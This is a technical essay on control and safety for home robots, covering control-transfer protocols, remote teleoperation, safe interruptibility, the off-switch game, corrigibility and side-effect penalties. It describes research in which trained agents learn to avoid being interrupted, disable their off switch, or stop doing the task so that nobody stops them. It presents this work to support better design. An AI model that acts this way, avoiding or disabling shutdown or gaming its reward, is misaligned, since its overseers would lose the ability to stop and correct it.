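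ISO 10218-1 does not cover a kitchen robot, but its maker can adopt the same rule. Let $A$, $N$ and $R$ each be 1 if the robot's own software, a person nearby or a remote operator can currently move it, and 0 otherwise. Then at every moment

$$A + N + R \le 1$$

When the sum is zero, as it can be during a transfer, the robot follows its table of defaults and accepts no commands. The safety controller has to enforce the limit because the planner is one of the parties competing for control.

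The limit on who may control the robot should apply to starting and steering it, but never to stopping it. Anyone in the kitchen, including a guest with no account, must be able to stop it.

The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 addresses the same problem through command devices, which ISO defines as devices that let an operator or user control the robot. These would include a phone app or a headset. The table pairs some of the draft's clauses with defaults that the kitchen robot's maker could choose.

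| Clause in the draft | Example in the kitchen | Possible default |
|---|---|---|
| **6.12.3, connection and disconnection** | The phone steering the robot runs out of battery | Hold, then set down the load and park |
| **6.12.5, multiple command devices** | Two people open the app at once | The first keeps control; the second can stop the robot or request control |
| **6.12.7, protection against unauthorised use** | A former tenant still has the password | Only named people can take control, and the owner approves each remote session |
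| **6.14, operational modes** | A remote operator takes over from the robot's software | The robot changes mode visibly and only while holding still |

An operator who moves the arms directly is probably using the draft's manual mode, while one who chooses the next task and leaves the movements to the VLA policy is probably using semi-autonomous mode. The difference matters when the connection drops, because in manual mode the arm has no autonomous plan to complete.

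### A protocol for transferring control

A transfer of control could follow six steps:

1. **Request.** The robot or a person asks for the transfer and gives a reason. The robot stops and holds.
2. **State report.** The robot sends the new controller a short description of its situation.
3. **Acknowledgement.** The new controller confirms the main hazard by naming it, for example "hot jug, right gripper". Pressing "OK" is not enough, because people do that without reading.
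4. **Transfer.** The safety controller removes the old controller's access, deletes any queued movements and then gives access to the new one.
5. **Confirmation.** The robot announces who is now in control, both aloud and to the previous controller. The arms respond only while the new controller holds down a switch.
6. **Fallback.** If no one acknowledges the report within 30 seconds, nobody gains control. The robot sets down its load if it can, and otherwise keeps holding and calls for help.

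The robot should normally set the jug down before it begins. The state report below covers a case in which it can't, because every surface within reach is full.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| **Main hazard** | Glass jug of water in the right gripper, 1.5 kg. Temperature not measured; treat as hot. |
| **Position** | Jug level, 1.1 m above the floor, over the edge of the counter |
| **People** | One adult 1.5 m to the left. A child was by the table 20 seconds ago and is now out of view. |
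| **In control now** | Nobody. The robot is holding, with its policy disconnected. |
| **Reason for the request** | No clear surface within reach. The robot asked aloud and got no answer. |
| **Unfinished** | Carrying the water to the table. The robot lit the left-hand hob, which is still on. |
| **Faults** | Left wrist camera blurred |
| **Limits** | Battery can hold the jug for 50 minutes. Video delay is 0.2 seconds. |
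| **If nobody accepts** | In 30 seconds the robot sounds an alarm and keeps holding. |

The robot's report lists the hazard first because an operator may read only one line. It also separates what the robot has measured from what it assumes. If the robot reported only "hot water", an operator might think a sensor had confirmed it, and then trust the same robot when it reported "cold water".

### How long a person needs before taking control

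Much of the evidence comes from automated driving. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct what they had seen. People placed the other cars more accurately as the scenes got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

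People often take control before they understand the situation. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which drivers without time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds may not yet know how fast the car behind is approaching.

Things happen more slowly in a kitchen than on a motorway, but a remote operator starts with less information than a driver, who can feel the car move. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* compares working with a headset and two hand controllers to pouring wine with numb hands. A cautious starting point would be to show the operator live video for at least 20 seconds before the arms respond. The robot may hold the jug for only 10 seconds (row 2 of the table), which is another reason to set it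 down before asking for help. The maker should then measure how long its own operators need, by pausing the video and asking them where the people are and which way they are moving.

### Remote operation at home

NEO, a walking humanoid for the home from the company 1X, already has three possible controllers. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot does simple tasks by itself. For harder ones, the owner can schedule an "Expert" from the company to supervise it remotely. The owner can also steer it from anywhere with an app and a headset. The page does not explain which controller has priority.

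Remote operators do much of the work so far. Merritt reports that the humanoid robot NEO did none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal test autonomously (*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, 2025). In July 2026, Mielnik still expected operators to control the robot when it reached American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described it as on sale but run by an operator in a headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

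NEO signals remote control with lights around its ears, but accounts differ on what the lights mean. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that they turn blue when an operator has permission to take over. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* reports that they light up when remote control is active. If BGR is right, a visitor who sees a blue light can't tell whether anyone is watching or moving the robot at that moment. The lights also show other things, such as battery level.

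The kitchen robot should have one light that shows whether someone can see through its cameras and another that shows whether someone can move its arms. It should also announce aloud when a remote session begins and ends, because a guest won't know what the colours mean and someone at the stove may have their back turned.

Privacy settings can conflict with safety. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners of the NEO robot can choose when an operator may take control, mark areas as off limits and blur people in the video. If blurring made a toddler hard to see, an operator using the robot to carry something could walk it into the child. The maker should hide faces but keep each person's outline and distance visible.

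Road to VR also reports that NEO can't pick up hot, heavy or sharp things, according to 1X's chief executive. This is a sensible restriction for remote work, and it would rule out the jug. A maker who allows an operator to carry hot water has to plan for the owner ending the session while the robot is partway across the room. BGR reports that NEO's owners can end a scheduled task at any time. When the kitchen robot's owner ends a session, the operator should lose access at once. The robot should keep holding the jug under its own defaults and give a spoken warning before it moves to set the jug down.

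## Training a robot that does not avoid being interrupted

An emergency stop works regardless of what the policy has learned, but only if someone is there to press it. A robot that learns from reward can learn to avoid situations where people press it.

Suppose the kitchen robot also carries laundry to the bedroom. The short route passes the top of the stairs and earns a reward of 10. The long route avoids the stairs but takes more time, so it earns 6. The owner worries about the stairs and stops the robot on half of its trips by the short route, and those trips earn nothing. The short route now earns 5 on average, so a robot trained to maximise reward will learn to take the long one.

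A robot that takes the long route because it was stopped on the short one has learned about the stops, not about the danger of falling, even though the result may look good. If the owner can stop it only from the hallway, the robot gets the most reward by taking the long route when the owner is there and the short route otherwise.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same problem in a warehouse. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Fetching is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

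Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $a$ is an action and $\pi$ is the policy the robot is learning. $I(h)$ is 1 if someone has called for an interruption and 0 if not (values in between are also possible). $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is what the robot does when interrupted, such as holding still. $\theta_t$ is the probability that a call at time $t$ takes effect.

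The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any $\pi_{\text{stop}}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 lets $\pi$ become as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Stops then change what the robot does at the time without changing what it eventually learns to do.

Whether a learning method qualifies can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target:

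$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

In both, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the robot took there.

Beside the stairs, driving on is worth 10 and holding still is worth 0. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning assigns the approach to the stairs a value of 10, however often the owner makes the robot hold still. If the owner does this half the time, Sarsa averages the two values and assigns the approach 5, so the robot learns to prefer the long route, which is worth 6. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the forced action in Sarsa's update target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

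This works only if the robot's log records the stop as an action. If the log instead records that the robot drove on and earned nothing, Q-learning will also estimate the value of driving on as 5.

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in all of them. A kitchen doesn't meet the reachability condition, because a robot that breaks a jug can't return to the state in which the jug was whole. In the proof, the robot can also ignore some stops early in training, because it might otherwise never explore the places where people always stop it. The maker of a home robot can't allow that under the Machinery Regulation. If people always stop the robot at the stairs, it may therefore never learn what lies beyond them, but that is an acceptable loss.

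Orseau and Armstrong do not know whether every learning method, such as those that search directly for a good policy, can be made safely interruptible. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., for which the robot should prepare. A robot that learns as if it will never be stopped has no reason to put down a jug before a scheduled shutdown, so the table of defaults still has to require it to.

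### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a reason for a robot to avoid being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores what would give a robot a reason to allow it. The robot in the game tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

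Suppose the robot is considering emptying a jug that someone has left on the counter. Emptying it is worth +10 if the person wants it emptied (probability 0.6) and −20 if they still need the water (probability 0.4). The person knows which is true.

- **Acting at once:** $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Deferring to the person:** $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$

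The robot does best by deferring because the person stops it only when emptying the jug would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth

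$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20\,e = 6 - 14e$$

This stays above zero until the person is wrong about 43% of the time. However, that margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's estimate that the person wants the jug emptied | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | −2 | 6 | 43% |
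| **95%** | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| **99%** | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| **100%** | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot can be right to bypass an unreliable person if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But misplaced confidence can lead a robot to act when it should ask. Suppose the true probability is 60%, the robot's estimate is 99%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot will empty the jug without asking and lose 2 on average, when asking would have gained 5.3.

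*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. But makers can't just maximize this uncertainty, because a robot that is unsure about everything gets little done.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the argument relies on the robot's software working correctly, when a stop button is meant to guard against faults in that software. Suppose a programming error flips a sign, so that the robot counts the loss of 20 as a gain of 20. The robot then rates emptying the jug as good whether or not the person needs the water, so "stop" gives it no useful information and nothing the person says can change its choice.

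In Carey's example, the robot has a 10% chance of such an error. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown command, the expected result is negative whatever the person does. If the command always takes effect, the person can achieve an expected gain of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can take a path on which the button doesn't work. Carey therefore recommends combining a small, verified shutdown module that can override everything else with a learning system that has no incentive to get around it. The kitchen robot's safety controller already provides the override, but whether the robot has an incentive to get around it depends on training.

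### What an agent that accepts correction should do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. They set five aims for the goals of a system with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
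4. Any other systems it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

A corrigible system should also not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should repair a broken safety device or at least report it. To apply this to the kitchen robot, the maker needs to define what counts as a working button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a definition that suits a physical robot. The off switch works in a given state if the robot is off after it waits for the person and receives "off". A robot parked with its button against the wall would fail, because nobody could press it.

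The second and third aims tend to conflict. Suppose finishing a task earns 10. If shutting down on command earns 2, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button. If it earns 15, the robot gains by provoking people to press it, perhaps by driving towards the stairs. Setting the two rewards equal removes both incentives, but Carey shows that even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button, such as a slightly shorter route, gives the robot a reason to avoid it again. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five aims. They also doubted that penalties for misbehaviour would solve the problem, since a capable system might search for ways around them.

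### How far this applies to present robots

Soares and colleagues note that simple machines are easy to switch off. The problem they study arises when a system can consider disabling its shutdown button or manipulating the people who might press it. A VLA policy that outputs the next second of movement doesn't consider such plans, but the robot on the stairs can still learn to avoid stops by trial and error alone.

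A policy trained only by imitation receives no reward that an interruption could reduce. It learns from an interruption only if developers add the recording to its training data, and then it learns to copy what the operator did. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes one such system. When the robot is about to fail, the operator returns it to a state it was in within the last five seconds, takes over and finishes the task.

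Training a robot to copy human takeovers has its own risks. *ROVE* (2026) reports that operators who take over a humanoid often hesitate or pull its hands back while they adjust to its posture. A policy trained to imitate these takeovers also hesitated, and it did worse than one trained on ordinary demonstrations alone.

Reinforcement learning can make better use of such data, but it also introduces a reward that a stop can affect. The details differ between systems. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use a reward that suits almost any task:

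$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Amin and colleagues label every movement in a human correction as good, as does *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoids for shops. Neither label penalises the robot for needing correction. But training also deducts reward for time, at one point per movement, and Amin and colleagues' robot makes 50 movements a second. If a maker left the recording running while someone held the robot still for 20 seconds, the robot would lose 1,000 points. Training would then discourage whatever the robot tends to do just before people stop it.

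*ROVE* avoids this problem by cutting the pause before a takeover out of the recording. It then applies a penalty of 500 for the takeover itself, the same as for failing the task. Over three rounds of training, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The penalty makes sense there because the supervisor stepped in only when the robot seemed about to fail. In a home, the robot would be penalised as if it had failed even when someone said "stop, I need to get past".

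Training could also create the opposite incentive, rewarding a robot for behaviour that leads to an interruption. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots doing eight tasks, and it reached an average score of 95%. A successful attempt earned a reward of 1, even if a person had stepped in to rescue it, and a failed attempt earned 0. A rescued robot could therefore receive credit for the movements that got it into trouble. Wang and colleagues do not report robots getting into trouble for this reason. They did find that estimating value over many steps worked less well once the robots were learning during deployment, possibly because those steps mixed the policy's actions with a person's. Sarsa has a similar weakness.

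### Training a robot to need fewer interventions

Some methods deliberately train the robot to avoid interventions. *RLIF* (2023) derives its reward from an expert's decisions about when to intervene, and *UniIntervene* (2026) includes a penalty for each intervention in its training objective. This works well if people intervene only when the robot makes a mistake, and if avoiding mistakes means doing the task.

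*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how a robot can fail at its task when it is trained to avoid being interrupted. In the paper's simulation, a spacecraft received a reward of −1 for each emergency stop, which happened when it descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, it avoided being stopped by staying away from the ground altogether, so it never landed.

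Their remedy adds a cost for departing from the policy the craft had before this training, $\pi_0$. The new policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t, a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies differ and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference. With this addition the craft learned to land. All the tests were simulations in which software, not people, decided when to stop. The method would probably keep the kitchen robot delivering laundry, but it could still favour trips when the hallway is empty, because it still penalises stops.

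In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to predict when its operator would take over and to avoid those situations. They kept the prediction out of the estimates of future reward so that the operator's habits would not distort those estimates. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps by the end of training, compared with 11.3% under a similar method without the prediction.

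Fewer takeovers could mean that the robot makes fewer mistakes or that it has become better at avoiding its supervisor. Yin and colleagues therefore also tested the hand with takeovers disabled. It opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts, against 15 of 20 for the other method, which suggests that it had improved at the task. Families won't interrupt a robot as consistently as the operator in this study, who followed a strict rule of taking over only when the hand was about to drop something or leave its workspace.

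The maker can avoid most of these problems by penalising the dangerous behaviour and leaving interruptions out of the reward. For example, the laundry robot could lose reward for driving within half a metre of the stairs, whether or not anyone stops it. It would then take the long route even when nobody is watching.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted trip from the training data can introduce a bias of its own. If the owner stops the robot whenever it gets too close to the stairs, only the uneventful trips remain, and the stairs look safer than they are. The maker should keep each trip up to the stop, including any penalty for getting too close, and for the rest of the trip use the robot's estimate of what continuing would have earned, as Q-learning does, instead of entering zero.

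Remote operators should also record why they stepped in, so that training can treat "about to drop the jug" as a mistake and "someone needed to get past" as neutral. These records matter more as robots pool their experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a policy trained on up to 96 robots at once. When robots share a policy, a habit of avoiding people in hallways could spread from a few homes to all of them.

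## Penalising side effects

A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require, such as knocking over a vase, dragging a rug into a doorway or putting a jug down on someone's homework. A robot's maker can deduct reward for a specific behaviour, such as driving near the stairs, only if someone has thought of it, and nobody can write a separate deduction for every possible side effect. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to replace the list of deductions with one general penalty on change.

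### What a task description leaves out

The instruction "Take the jug to the table" describes one change and leaves unstated that nearly everything else should stay as it was. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, relate this difficulty to the frame problem, the problem of specifying everything that an action does *not* change, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The intended effects are easy to list, but a list of non-effects would have to include the vase, the rug, the cat's bowl and everything else in the house, and it would differ from one house to another.

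*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) separates a reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers find the task part relatively easy to specify, because the task is why they built the robot. The environment part has to cover whatever else might happen while the robot works. Designers usually add a penalty after each accident, which does nothing to prevent kinds of accident that haven't happened yet.

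More capable models have not removed the problem. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, in control of a real robot arm. One task was to carry a cup of water along a path over a bare memory module, and another was to wipe such a module with a wet tissue. The paper reports that failures seen in simulation also caused physical damage with the real arm. Each task was run only once, so the result shows that such damage can happen but not how common it is.

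### The general form

An impact penalty charges the robot for change itself, including changes nobody listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the robot's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference between the two states, and the weight $\beta$ (written $\lambda$ in other papers) sets how heavily to penalise that difference. The choice of baseline raises separate problems, but for comparing deviation measures it is enough to use the state the room would be in if the robot had paused instead of taking its last action.

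A penalty on irreversible changes lets the robot weigh them against the value of the task. A flat ban would be simpler, but it would also forbid making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Going round a vase takes a few extra seconds, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. The reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

### Measuring the size of a change

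An obvious measure is whether the robot could undo what it did. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. A state that the robot can reach quickly scores close to 1, and one it can never reach scores 0. The penalty would then be $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred.

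**Relative reachability**, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, counts how many states the robot has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ R(s'_t; z_k) - R(s_t; z_k)\big)$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_K$ are all the possible states. The sum includes only losses, so making new states reachable costs nothing.

This does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but each additional vase adds less to the penalty. Suppose a state records only which vases are intact, and take $\gamma = 1$. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, a penalty of 0.5. A second brings the total to 0.75 and a third to 0.875. The tenth adds only about 0.001, so a robot that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to avoid more.

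**Attainable utility preservation** comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It replaces states with a set of other tasks, called auxiliary tasks, and measures how much the robot's ability to do them has changed. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the penalty is the mean absolute change:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

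where $V_i(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still earn on auxiliary task $i$ starting from state $s$. Turner and colleagues divide the summed change by the total value of the auxiliary tasks after a pause, instead of by $n$.

The **future-task method**, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, adds a reward instead of subtracting a penalty. Its reasoning fits a household robot well: side effects matter because someone will ask for something else later, in the same room. The extra reward is

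$$\text{extra reward} = \beta\, D \sum_i p_i\, \gamma^{m_i}$$

if actions have predictable results. $p_i$ is the probability that the next task is $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of steps that task would take from the robot's present state or from the baseline, whichever is longer. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. If putting flowers in the vase would take 20 steps either way and $\gamma$ is 0.99, that task contributes $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ to the sum before weighting. If the robot has broken the vase, the task contributes nothing. It also contributes nothing if the vase would have broken anyway, so the robot gains nothing by interfering.

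| Measure | What it needs to know | What it has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative reachability** | Every possible state, and what a pause would lead to | Reachability between every pair of states |
| **Attainable utility preservation** | A set of auxiliary tasks, and which action counts as a pause | One value estimate per auxiliary task |
| **Future tasks** | How likely each later task is, and a default course of action | The steps to each task's goal, from the present state and from the baseline |

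Given the first row, relative reachability can't be used in its exact form in a home. Twenty objects that can each be in any of ten places give $10^{20}$ arrangements, not counting the robot's position. Krakovna and colleagues describe the exact calculation as intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

### A vase in the way

Suppose the kitchen robot has to deliver a mug, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The maker has chosen three auxiliary tasks: putting flowers in the vase, dusting a shelf and fetching a book. The table shows how much each task would still be worth after each choice the robot could make.

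| Choice | Reward for the delivery | Flowers | Dusting | Book | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Push past the vase** | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.267 |
| **Go round** | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.020 |

Going round slightly lowers all three values because it takes time. With weight $\lambda$, the two routes score

$$\text{push: } 1.0 - 0.267\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{go round: } 0.9 - 0.020\lambda$$

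The two options score equally when $\lambda = 0.1 / 0.247$, so going round scores higher once the weight exceeds about 0.40. If the weight exceeds 45, the small penalty for going round outweighs its reward, and the robot scores highest by pausing and never delivering the mug.

The width of the range from 0.41 to 45 depends on the choice of auxiliary tasks. If the maker used 30 tasks and only one involved the vase, the mean change from breaking it would fall to 0.027, and the robot would go round only if the weight were above 15. With 40 tasks, the two routes would have the same penalty, so no weight would make the robot go round. A long list of tasks can therefore protect the vase less well than a short one. The numbers also differ between versions of the method. With Turner and colleagues' scaling, the threshold in the original example is 0.31 instead of 0.41.

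Because the measure uses absolute change, it penalises improvements as well as damage. Washing a dirty pan makes the robot better able to cook, and this incurs the same penalty as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues accept this because penalising any change discourages the robot from disabling its off switch, which a penalty on losses alone would not do. A robot that has been switched off can do none of its auxiliary tasks, so disabling the switch keeps the values of those tasks high.

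### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Most tests of these measures date from 2018 to 2020 and used gridworlds, small simulated grids where the agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. Behaviour was scored from 0, for pushing the box into the corner, to 1, for the best safe behaviour. An agent without a penalty for side effects scored 0. An agent with the simple penalty on irreversible change also scored 0, because both routes are technically irreversible. Agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored close to 1, averaged over 20 runs.

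However, the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that included the side effect. A robot maker can do this only if it already knows which side effects to look for.

Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five worlds, each with a different side effect. They gave it 30 auxiliary rewards made of random numbers, so that none of them described the side effect. The penalty weight was 0.67 in every world.

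| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Avoids it |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Avoids it | Fails | Avoids it |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

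Relative reachability failed with the conveyor belt because of the baseline in that version, not the measure. In the first world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. This may be because a random reward gives some value to every state, so almost any damage affects all the auxiliary values. Household tasks such as dusting don't have that property, which is why the effect of breaking the vase can be hard to detect among 40 of them.

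The last column describes an agent that had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch. It compared disabling the switch now with pausing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch in time. With the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the value of staying on was 250 in one case and 249 in the other, so the penalty was very small. A robot in a real kitchen has no perfect model, so this failure is more relevant to it than the planning agent's result.

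The future-task experiments better show how the calculation scales. Krakovna and colleagues compared an exact version with one that estimated the values with a small neural network. They used the highest weight that still let the agent do its task, a rule that doesn't require knowing the side effects. The table gives the average number of side effects per run.

| Agent | Vase on the route | Box near a corner | Two coins, two boxes | Three coins, three boxes |
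|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra reward** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Reward for reversibility** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Future tasks, exact** | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| **Future tasks, neural network** | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly in worlds with fewer than three boxes, but it could not run with three. The approximate version, which uses a network, could run, but it still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward. Only the approximate version is feasible in a kitchen, so its results are the relevant ones there.

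In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells persist, spread or die according to fixed rules. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns, and any other patterns it disrupts are side effects. A single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough to prevent many of these disruptions, with a modest loss of task performance. SafeLife is much larger than a five-square room, but it is still a game on a grid and doesn't include a robot's arms and cameras or physical hazards such as spills.

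### Setting the weight while the robot works

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range can be very narrow. Lowering the weight in fixed steps may then take the robot straight from doing nothing to causing damage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during operation instead. They also generalise what it multiplies. Their penalty has the same shape as attainable utility preservation:

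$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0)\big|$$

where $a_0$ is the baseline action. But each $q_i$ can be any score, not only the value of an auxiliary task. For the kitchen robot, one score might be the distance from a held object to the nearest edge, and another might be a language model's rating of how tidy the result would look. This removes the need to solve every auxiliary task first, which was the most expensive part of the original method.

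The robot chooses the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. The weight then changes after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss (for example, 1 if the action broke something and 0 if not), $\alpha$ is the loss rate the maker will accept, and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a breakage raises the weight by 0.099 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.001.

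Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss over the first $t+1$ actions:

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t + 1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough that the robot always chooses the baseline action. Suppose $\bar\lambda$ is 5. If the robot starts with a weight of 0, the limit after 1,000 actions is 6.1%, far above the 1% target. If it starts at 5, the limit is 1.1%, but at first the robot does nothing useful. A maker who wants the guarantee to mean something in the first weeks has to accept a robot that begins by mostly standing still.

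They compared this method with a fixed weight in a simulated grid where an agent crossed terrain inhabited by eight animal species, which were plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. When the two methods harmed animals on about the same share of steps (22.9% and 22.5%), the adjusted weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. Its rate of harm also varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.1%, compared with 1.3%). In one winter example, the fixed-weight agent stood still for 33 steps in a row although there was little to harm.

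The weight keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, so a home robot takes more risks until its losses reach the permitted 1%. That may be acceptable for misplaced spoons but not for scalds, and Overman and Bayati caution that their method is poorly suited to very rare, catastrophic events. The proof also assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that someone reports each loss, although a bounded delay in reporting weakens the limit only slightly.

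### Which changes count, and for whom

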